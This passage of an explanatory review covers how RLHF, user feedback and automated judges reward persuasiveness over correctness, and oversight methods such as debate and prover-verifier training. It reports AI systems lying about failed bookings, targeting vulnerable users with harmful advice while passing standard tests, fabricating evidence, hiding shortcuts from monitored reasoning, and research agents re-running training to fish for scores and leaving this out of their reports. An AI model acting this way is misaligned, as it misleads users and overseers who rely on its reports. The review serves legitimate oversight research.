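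The results still support a narrower conclusion, that persuasiveness grew where training could not reward competence. The model usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise it. Once both had the story, being right was apparently the easier way to score well. Here a mistake in the code had left text out, but the same problem could arise without one whenever a question is too hard for both the system and whoever rates it.

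*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in another RLHF experiment. After training, more than 80% of responses received the top rating of 5, an increase of 48% over the baseline. But on the Marketplace benchmark, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). Approval and misleading language rose together, but these measures of how the model expressed itself don't show that it failed to become more useful.

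### Training a model to change minds

Researchers can also reward persuasion openly and measure the effect on accuracy. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no such conversation. They also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made, mostly using another language model whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

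The researchers tried two ways of making open-weight models more persuasive. In the first, they trained a model to imitate about 9,000 especially successful conversations. In the second, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion, then generated at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This is best-of-N selection, similar to the earlier example with 16 answers.

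| Change to the model | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Selecting replies with a reward model | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

Selecting for persuasion made the models more persuasive but slightly less accurate. Imitation improved their accuracy without making them more persuasive, so persuasiveness and accuracy can evidently change separately. The comparison between versions of GPT-4o is more dramatic but harder to interpret, because OpenAI has not disclosed everything it changed between them.

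The fall in accuracy looks more like a by-product of saying more than a sign that false claims persuade people better than true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that false claims have no such advantage. When they told one large model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. A larger number of inaccurate claims was also not associated with more persuasion once they had allowed for the total number of claims. Models persuaded best when they packed their replies with checkable claims, and the most densely packed conversations tended to be the least accurate. When told to concentrate on facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made accurate claims only 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions.

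Density doesn't fully explain the reward model's effect, though. Selection added only 1.15 claims per conversation. Across the instructions, each extra claim went with about 0.3 points of persuasion, so the extra claims would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points.

According to the theory, selection can only work on qualities that vary, and the results for commercial models fit this. Using a reward model to select among their replies added only 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the developers' own training had made the replies more alike, which left the reward model fewer differences to select on.

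Among models the researchers trained in the same way for ordinary conversation, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train such a model was associated with a 1.83-point increase in persuasion. Greater general ability seems to improve both qualities, whereas rewarding persuasion alone makes a model more persuasive but somewhat less accurate.

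Another important difference from RLHF is that people weren't judging whether an answer was correct, and many political questions have no correct answer. A shift in opinion isn't the same as trust in the system, and the accuracy of individual claims is only part of the system's competence. The result is best read as a test of what happens when a developer directly rewards a system for changing people's minds.

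Later work with stronger training found a much worse side effect. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, small language models played the prosecutor in games based on historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. Each had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to persuade another model, acting as a juror, to convict. The only substantial reward was the change in the juror's stated belief in guilt. When that belief started at 0.1, training raised the average shift from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller of the two main models, and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger. Over the same training, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six.

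In this experiment, training for persuasion also made the models worse at recognising their own fabrications. When the researchers asked them whether a claim was true according to the evidence, models from late in training accepted more false claims than earlier versions had, even though the later fabrications were easier to spot.

Logical appeals were also associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, but the reward didn't distinguish them from fabrication, so training could favour whichever was easier to find. The juror was a language model, which may explain why fabrication helped here but brought no clear benefit with Hackenburg and colleagues' human participants. The same model also identified the fabrications, so its errors could have affected the measurements of both belief and fabrication.

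### Feedback from annotators and from users

RLHF traditionally relies on paid annotators, but developers can also train on free feedback from ordinary users, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button. The two kinds of feedback create different incentives.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied the second kind. The researchers repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to behave safely, on approval from simulated users. In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, and after training, the chatbot often told them that the booking had gone through. Similar training taught it to encourage users' harmful habits and to agree with extreme political opinions.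 Other models, with up to 27 billion parameters, changed in the same direction.

The booking experiment resembles the reading task with its missing stories. No reply could make the tool work, so training could only reward the chatbot for keeping the user happy, not for making a successful booking.

In another version, the chatbot acted as a kind of therapist, and only 2% of the simulated users approved when it encouraged harmful behaviour. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character and to behave badly only with them. An overseer who looked at averages would probably miss this, because the overall rate of harmful advice would be just 2% even if every one of those users received it. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

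Attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, did little to stop the harmful advice but improved scores on the standard tests. Using a second model to remove suspicious conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk people out of making them instead.

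Williams and colleagues explain why annotators should be harder to exploit in this way than users. A chatbot usually knows nothing about the annotator who will rate its answer, so training can teach it only habits that please annotators on average. With users, it can learn from the conversation what each one wants to hear. Users may also rate an answer before they know whether it was right, for example by clicking thumbs-up when a chatbot says it has made a booking, days before they discover that the booking doesn't exist. But users can also be better judges than annotators. A programmer who runs a chatbot's code knows whether it works, while an annotator may only have read it. Feedback collected after the outcome is known could therefore reward competence better than annotators' ratings do.

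The study's main weakness is that it had no real users. The researchers chose which replies the simulated users would like, so the study shows how training responds to such users, not how common they are. It also gave the chatbot obvious clues about who was easy to influence, although the researchers report that the exact clues didn't matter. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments with real people, giving the models personal information added only 0.43 points of persuasion on average. This suggests that real people are harder to tailor to than simulated ones, but it doesn't rule out targeting, because learning who will approve of a bad answer is different from tailoring a political argument.

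Carroll also worked on the re-examination of the reading experiment, and that paper makes the same distinction between user feedback and annotators' feedback. In it, Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for user feedback has already led deployed systems to mislead people, a problem that became widely known through GPT-4o in 2025. They doubt only that the original experiment shows how strongly ordinary training on annotators' feedback has the same effect.

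### Length, confidence and agreement in reward models

A reward model can learn annotators' habits as well as their standards. The most familiar of these habits is preferring longer answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same bias in reward models that score each step of a solution. It also describes reasoning models that pad their traces, and concludes that the problem persists across training methods.

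Developers have known for years that reward models can favour long answers, and some of their attempts to correct this have gone too far. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found significant length biases in every reward model it tested, but the direction varied. An older model picked correct answers of normal length no more often than chance, but usually picked them when they were long. Some newer models, whose developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for long answers, favoured short wrong answers over correct ones. A developer who tested these models only for a preference for long answers would have wrongly concluded that the length bias was gone.

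Sycophancy is harder to correct because agreement is often right. In Shapira and colleagues' analysis, optimisation can amplify a preference for agreement but can't create one, so a reward model that scores agreement with a false belief above correction must have learned this from raters whose comparisons favoured agreement. They also show that heavy training can increase sycophancy even if corrections score higher on average. This can happen when a few agreeable answers have exceptionally high scores, because heavy training gives those answers more and more weight.

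Removing one bias may also strengthen another. In the clearest demonstration so far, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a recent reward model and a length penalty, repeating each version of the training four times. The strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on free-response trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on a standard multiple-choice test didn't change.

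The model's stated confidence also became less informative. The chance that it stated more confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one fell from 0.72 to 0.65. For an overseer relying only on stated confidence, discrimination would fall from about 0.8 to 0.5.

Lamparth and colleagues explain this as a shift in training pressure from one rewarded feature to another. A length penalty discourages hedges such as "this may depend on" because they add words, and reward models tend to score the resulting blunter answers favourably. This is a plausible explanation for the rise in confidence, but the loss of accuracy may have a simpler cause: the penalty could also have discouraged the model from writing out steps that helped it find the answer.

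The same experiment also counts against the idea that RLHF inevitably makes models overconfident. Training without the length penalty left stated confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged. The penalty did not significantly change sycophancy. There was some reason to expect that it would, because across 14,375 answers by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, the answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for differences between models and prompts.

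Developers could easily overlook such trade-offs, because they usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers. Training then produces different answers, on which the correction may behave differently. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score based only on the fixed collection can always distinguish a successful correction from one that has shifted the bias elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in it. One published correction, for example, cut the overall correlation between length and reward on a standard set of prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five reward models now favoured shorter ones, and three of those four had a stronger length bias than before the correction. To detect this kind of failure, a developer has to train a model or select answers with the corrected reward, then measure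 the accuracy, length, confidence and sycophancy of the resulting answers. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods and found none with enough of these measurements reported to show that it had removed one bias without strengthening another.

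## Training arrangements meant to make persuasiveness depend on correctness

In Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, the reward model did not have access to the story, so training could reward an argument only for sounding right. Researchers have tried two ways to make false arguments earn less reward. Debate gives the model an opponent who can expose them, and prover-verifier training pairs the model with a weaker one that learns to detect them.

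### Debate and consultancy

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018. Two copies of a model argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. Both debaters can adopt a confident tone, so it should give neither an advantage. If the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood, evidence should help the debater with the right answer more.

Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can ask the model questions. They assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees scores 50%.

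In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate and consultancy on questions about science-fiction stories. Each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong one. The debaters and consultants, versions of GPT-4, could read the story, but the judges could not. The debaters wrote their speeches at the same time in each of three rounds, so they could reply only to earlier rounds. A program marked which quotations came from the story. To make the speeches more persuasive, the researchers generated 16 candidates for each and kept the one another model rated highest (best-of-16 selection).

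| Judge | Debate | Consultancy | No help |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| GPT-4 without the story | 76% | 54% | 48% |

When people judged a consultancy wrongly, 74% of the time it was because they couldn't get the consultant to reveal the passage that refuted the consultant's argument. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to quote that passage. When people judged a debate wrongly, the most common problem was that the debater with the right answer had chosen quotations badly.

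Khan and colleagues then varied how persuasive the models were. More persuasive debaters made the model judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate.

The decline in accuracy under consultancy may reflect a judge that became readier to agree, rather than one that got worse at telling right from wrong. If a judge's discrimination (d') stays at 1 while its acceptance threshold (c) falls from 0 to −1, its accuracy with a consultant who is wrong half the time drops from 69% to 62%. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports that the judge in this experiment sided with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, which caps its accuracy with them at 60%.

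The improvement under debate can't come from the judge becoming more or less willing to agree, because the judge has to reject one of the debaters. It is therefore the better evidence that persuasiveness depended on correctness.

Much of the model judge's accuracy came from the quotations. The judge became less accurate when the debaters could argue but not quote. It was most accurate when they could only quote, so the arguments evidently helped the debater with the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, that debater could invent a different story.

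### Training models to win

Khan and colleagues selected persuasive speeches but did not train the models to produce them. Arnesen and colleagues trained a small model (Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters) to do so, using the same kind of question about a story hidden from the judge. Their judge was a version of GPT-4 that they had trained on human verdicts to make it less prone to agreeing. For each turn in a debate, the program generated two speeches and played out the rest of the debate from each. It then trained the model to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in the debater's side, without using the correct answers in the reward.

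After training, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate (P < 0.000001). The debaters also quoted nearly twice as many words from the story.

Training consultants in the same way made them more persuasive but had no visible effect on the judge's accuracy. The judge agreed with them 36% of the time before this training and 50% afterwards. If accuracy stayed at 68%, its average over training, then d' stayed at about 1 while c fell from about 0.4 to 0. The theory predicts this pattern when only persuasiveness rises. The rise did no harm here because the judge had been too sceptical of consultants who were right half the time. The consultants seem to have quoted less as training went on, and their success carried over to a different judge much less reliably than the debaters' did.

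Debate's advantage might come from the opponent's criticism, or simply from the judge seeing both sides. To separate these effects, Arnesen and colleagues showed the judge speeches from two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. This setup resembles the two-sided explanations in Palod and colleagues' experiment. Averaged over training, the judge was right 68% of the time with one consultant, 75% with two and 77% with debaters.

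Signal detection theory predicts most of that gain. A judge who compares two independent impressions, instead of assessing one, should be right with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where Φ converts a z-score back into a share. An unbiased judge who scores 68% with one consultant has a d' of 0.94, and the formula then gives 75%. That leaves only about two points for the opponent to explain. Debates with a single round, in which nobody could reply to anybody, were also just as accurate as debates with two. The opponent's main contribution may come during training, when a debater who makes unsupported claims loses to one who quotes the story.

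These models are small and date from 2024, but later training experiments largely support the same conclusion. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. Wells and colleagues (2026) found that debate training with a weaker model as judge improved accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that debate training produced less reward hacking than ordinary training on a model's ratings. An opponent therefore seems to reduce the incentive to mislead without removing it.

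### When nothing is hidden from the judge

When the judge can't see the story, debaters can easily help by supplying text from it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether debate also helps when the judge's only disadvantage is being less capable. It used nine sets of questions, including sets on mathematics, logic, science and images. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater, and the judges were the same model or weaker ones.

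Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every kind of task. But when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate gave judges little or no advantage over answering the question alone. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with debate (P = 0.037), the improvement for Gemini 1.0 Pro could be chance (P = 0.1), and the strongest and weakest judges did worse. When there was a source text, judges did better by reading it than with any debate about it. More persuasive debaters still improved accuracy, but less than in Khan and colleagues' experiment.

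Consultancy is also a weak baseline when the consultant must defend a wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that other researchers have criticised the comparison for this reason. Kenton and colleagues therefore also looked at cases where the model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, which was right 71% to 88% of the time depending on the type of task. A lone consultant convinced the judge about equally often whether its answer was right or wrong. With an opponent present, the judge rejected far more of the wrong answers, but also some more of the right ones. On the hidden-text tasks, the judge was more accurate overall with the lone consultant, because the consultant was usually right.

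That result matters outside the laboratory because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, repeated the comparison with newer models and a fairer form of consultancy. One model solved a programming or logic problem and argued for its solution. In the debate version, a critic then said whether it agreed. The judge, a weaker model, could see the problem and the solution throughout. Elasky and colleagues scored judges by giving equal weight to identifying right and wrong solutions.

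| Debater and judge | Gain from adding a critic (points) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, code | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, code | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three pairs that benefited, the judge's false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while the judge rejected about as many correct solutions as before. So debate can help when nothing is hidden. This result is more encouraging than Kenton and colleagues', though the comparison here is with consultancy. A single criticism produced nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing.

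In the two pairs that failed, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge stopped checking once it had a critique. When gpt-oss-20B was the judge and reached a correct verdict, it had worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. It summarised the disagreement instead of testing who was right. A critic can apparently become another feature that builds trust if the judge trusts it without checking. Elasky and colleagues based this explanation of the failures on only five pairs, so it needs testing on others.

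### Debates judged by people

Later experiments with people favour debate over consultancy, though the gains are smaller than in Khan and colleagues' experiment. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from AI systems. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Consultancy also tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right.

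Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about unfamiliar developments in science and technology, with no source text hidden from the judges. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (P = 0.028) and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy.

The headline gain overstates the benefit of debate, because people in that group started below 50% and answering at random the second time would have brought them up to 50%. The percentages imply 92 people in the debate group, so the 95% confidence interval for their final accuracy runs from about 47% to 68%. The difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy could also be due to chance (P about 0.24). This experiment is therefore weak evidence that debate leads people to the truth on such questions, although it is consistent with the COVID-19 result.

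Among model judges in the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop of borderline significance.

The assumption that truth is easier to defend also seems weaker when nobody argues back. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that a single AI system was equally persuasive for true and false answers when people were unsure. False answers did worse only when people were already confident of the truth. In one experiment, arguing for the truth gave AI persuaders a smaller advantage than it gave human ones. If that advantage shrinks as models become more persuasive, overseers will depend more on an opponent or some other check.

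### Prover-verifier training

Training can also penalise a convincing falsehood without using an opponent. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family, the prover, to solve grade-school maths problems in a way that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. They call a solution legible if a reader can follow it well enough to spot any errors.

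Training alternates between the two models. The verifier first learns to score solutions from correct and incorrect examples. The prover then earns reward for solutions that convince the verifier, which must be correct in its helpful role and incorrect in its "sneaky" role. In the next round, the researchers add the prover's solutions to the verifier's examples and retrain the verifier from its original state, so it learns to catch errors that the previous version missed.

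Let V′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the prover's other attempts at the same problem in that role. In the helpful role, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if the solution is right and } V' > 0,\\ -V' & \text{if the solution is wrong and } V' > 0,\\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0. \end{cases}$$

If a wrong solution scores above average, the prover therefore receives a larger penalty the more convincing the solution is. Ordinary RLHF has no such penalty.

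The formula requires knowing the right answers. Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover with the verifier's score alone, which is closer to RLHF. In the first round, the prover eventually found wrong solutions that scored well, and its accuracy collapsed. Retraining the verifier on those solutions generally postponed the collapse, but a small pilot study found no significant improvement in how well people could check the prover's solutions.

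### The price of legibility

Rewarding only correct answers has a different drawback. Kirchner and colleagues' prover became highly accurate this way, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became almost unintelligible. People with 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the work, reports that they made nearly twice as many errors as on solutions from a less heavily trained prover. Wen and colleagues' control run also increased competence without making the system easier to trust.

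With prover-verifier training, people's checking became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they could check the helpful solutions only about as well as those from before training, but the prover solved substantially more problems. Its accuracy rose about half as much as it did when training rewarded correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax".

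The main test of how well people check solutions had 75 participants and nearly 16,000 judgements, but it covered only helpful solutions. An overseer also needs to know whether people can catch deliberately wrong ones. According to the paper's abstract, people became worse at this as training went on. That result comes from the pilot, in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue or practice could have affected it. If it is right, the training that makes helpful solutions easier to check also produces a model whose deliberately wrong solutions are harder to catch.

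The legibility tax may be avoidable. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem without having to be legible and training another to rewrite the solution for a reader. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) reports that this approach made solutions more legible with no loss of accuracy. Accuracy is easy to preserve when the solver doesn't change, and nobody has yet measured whether people check the rewritten solutions better. The rewritten text is also a post-hoc explanation, though this matters little in mathematics if a reader can verify each step.

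### The gap between the model and its judge

Both arrangements are meant for overseers who are less capable than the system, but they seem to work only when the gap in capability is within a limited range. Kirchner and colleagues got similar training behaviour from verifiers built with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were poor. A verifier as large as the prover led to accurate but illegible solutions, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. Kirchner and colleagues caution that better settings might have prevented these failures.

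Debate has a similar problem with both weak and strong judges. On Kenton and colleagues' tasks without hidden text, the weakest judge apparently couldn't use the arguments, and the strongest, which was the same model as the debaters, had little to learn from them. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Engels and colleagues that compared several methods of oversight across a range of abilities. Debate did best for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversaw, but every method's success rate fell as the overseen system became stronger.

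These experiments also used questions whose answers the researchers already knew. They needed known answers to measure accuracy, but such questions may also favour the methods, because it is possible to check whether a quotation is in the story or a program passes its tests. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a critic could help in the same way with a scientific proposal, by pointing out a hidden assumption for the judge to examine. They haven't tested this, and a judge may find it much harder to decide whether such an objection is sound than to check a quotation.

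## Deployed systems, leaderboards and laboratory reports

Companies that run AI products seldom change one thing at a time or publish what happened to users who kept the old version. Observing their systems can show that people outside the laboratory reward pleasing manners over good answers. It usually can't show what made a system behave that way, because there is no comparison group. It also can't show how common the problem is, because the best-known cases drew attention when something went wrong. Even a clear rise in approval may mean that the system improved, so interpreting each case requires knowing how the system's competence changed.

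### An update that users liked

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it four days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published just afterwards, describes the new replies as overly supportive but disingenuous and says they resulted from too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

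OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like a reply. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the model S = Q + wP, this amounts to a rise in w.

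That was an early assessment, and neither account mentions retraining the model without the thumbs signal to see whether the flattery went away. Williams and colleagues' experiments with simulated users make the explanation plausible, but how much the thumbs signal contributed is unknown.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual test questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they mostly worried about its tone and didn't identify the problem as sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to trust the users' approval over the testers' unease.

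An A/B test has a comparison group, which makes it better evidence than most observations of deployed systems. If OpenAI assigned users at random, as companies normally do, the update as a whole probably raised approval. But the test covered all the changes together, so it can't show which ones users liked, and OpenAI published no figures.

The update's effect on the model's competence is less clear. The good results on test questions suggest that its mathematics and coding didn't collapse, but without scores nobody outside OpenAI can say whether or how they changed. The model surely became a worse adviser, because someone who asks whether a plan is sensible needs a reply that depends on the plan. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the accuracy of GPT-4o's claims, but the latest version they tested was from March 2025, before this update.

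Users were also only partly fooled. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday, and by Sunday early usage and feedback had convinced it that something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation, and on Monday it started restoring the old version. People may enjoy a flattering reply and still object when every reply flatters them. A thumbs-up on one message can't record that objection. This fits OpenAI's admission that it had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

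### Ranking models by popular vote

Public leaderboards give developers another reason to please people. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, whose votes were used to train one of Wen and colleagues' reward models, choose between answers from two anonymous models. The site turns the votes into ratings with a formula like the one used for chess players. A model can gain votes by being right, but also by writing a longer answer or formatting it as neat lists.

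In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, who helped to run the site, introduced an adjustment for this in *Does Style Matter?*. They estimated the ratings and the effect of style together:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B + \gamma x)}}.$$

Here r is a model's strength, x is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is the effect of that difference on the vote. The actual calculation has separate style terms for length, headings, bold text and lists. The γ for length was 0.249, about eight times as large as any of the others. If two models are equally strong, the one whose answer is one standard deviation longer should therefore win about 56% of the time.

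Many models on the leaderboard have similar ratings, so even an effect this small can move a model several places. After the adjustment, two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and the largest Llama 3.1 model rose. In 2025, the site made the adjusted ranking its default.

The adjustment separates style from competence less cleanly than the formula suggests. Longer answers may win partly because they contain more useful working, in which case the adjustment removes credit for some real quality along with the padding. It also doesn't correct for features it doesn't measure, such as warmth or flattery. To measure the effect of length alone, researchers would have to ask visitors to vote on longer and shorter versions of the same answer, much as Steyvers and colleagues did with explanations.

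A dispute over Meta's Llama 4 showed how much a model's rank could depend on tuning for conversation. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417, which put the model second on the leaderboard. The rating belonged to a version adapted for chat, which Meta's announcement called experimental, and not to the version that people could download. The site's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. They published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, in which many of its answers were long, chatty and full of emojis. The downloadable version then entered the rankings in about 32nd place.

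The two versions were variants of the same model, so this case is closer to a controlled comparison than most outside a laboratory. Differences in length and formatting probably explain only a small part of the gap. With the style adjustment switched on, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth, still far above the public version's 32nd. Visitors evidently liked something else about it, perhaps its friendliness or better answers. Meta didn't release the experimental version, so outsiders couldn't test both versions on questions with known answers, and their relative competence remains unknown. Tuning for chat seems unlikely to have improved Maverick's mathematics as much as the difference in rank would imply.

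Some of the success may also have been luck. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private variants on the site before releasing Llama 4. The operators dispute several of the paper's conclusions. But any developer who tests many variants and publishes only the best score is doing best-of-N selection. Even if all 27 variants were equally good, the highest measured rating would be about two standard errors too high on average.

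### Automated judges

Asking people to vote is slow, so developers increasingly use one language model to grade another's answers. These automated judges share some human weaknesses and have a few of their own. In a study by Lukassen and colleagues, for example, automated judges approved more forecasts, both sound and corrupted, when a fluent written account came with them.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed. The researchers were training a model to solve problems, with a second model judging each answer against the correct one. The first model stopped solving problems and instead produced short phrases of the sort that usually introduce a solution, because the judge often marked them as right. The judge's approval rose while the model's competence fell to almost nothing. Several widely used judges, including large ones,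 made the same mistake. The fault was fairly easy to repair, since adding examples of such empty answers to a judge's training data nearly eliminated it.

The judge was given the correct answer, so the difficulty of the questions did not cause its mistake. A person would hardly ever accept an introduction as a solution, so an automated judge's errors may not resemble a human overseer's.

Judges also respond to how certain an answer sounds. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2025) tested judges, including GPT-4o, on answers with and without phrases that express certainty or doubt. The judges tended to mark down answers containing either kind of phrase, and they penalized doubt more heavily. Training a model on such judgements would teach it to hide its doubts, including justified ones that help an overseer decide what to check. These judges are now old, and later ones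 may be less easily swayed.

Another bias, models' preference for their own output, doesn't seem to be weaker in more capable models. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were no less prone to this bias and sometimes more so.

However, a strong model may favour its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested this on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding. Much of the capable models' preference for their own answers was justified, and models that were better at a task were also better at judging it. But when a strong model had got a question wrong, it was especially likely to prefer its own wrong answer, which made its remaining errors harder for it to catch. Writing out a long chain of reasoning before judging reduced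 this harmful part of the bias.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts then fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts taken without mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The fuller safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that signs of shortcuts became 26% more common, so the model's conduct got worse as its reasoning came to look cleaner.

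### Research reports that oversold weak results

A model that does research also writes the report on it, and the people who commissioned the work may read only the report. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has compared such reports with the work behind them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to invent a better way of training language models. The benchmark was a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen.

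Neither model came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. The figure fell to 15% after Epoch accounted for the method's much slower training and excluded improvements outside the task. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

Both models nevertheless reported inflated results. When their methods made little progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. Their records show that both recognised this. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model in training). It mentioned them in its report only in passing and only for some of the measures, and Sol left its repeats out of its report.

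The reports also described the new methods in great detail, although the methods did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye note that this wasn't directly untrue. It resembles the paltering that *Machine Bullshit* measured after RLHF. Readers normally take a detailed account of a method as a sign that the method matters, so the detail here built trust in components that hardly contributed.

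Epoch's researchers recognized that the reports oversold their results, but only by checking each result. They did not ask other people to judge the reports, so the test doesn't show how many readers would have believed them. It also doesn't show that training for approval caused the overselling. Owen and Bye consider deliberate cheating, confusion and incoherence all possible explanations.

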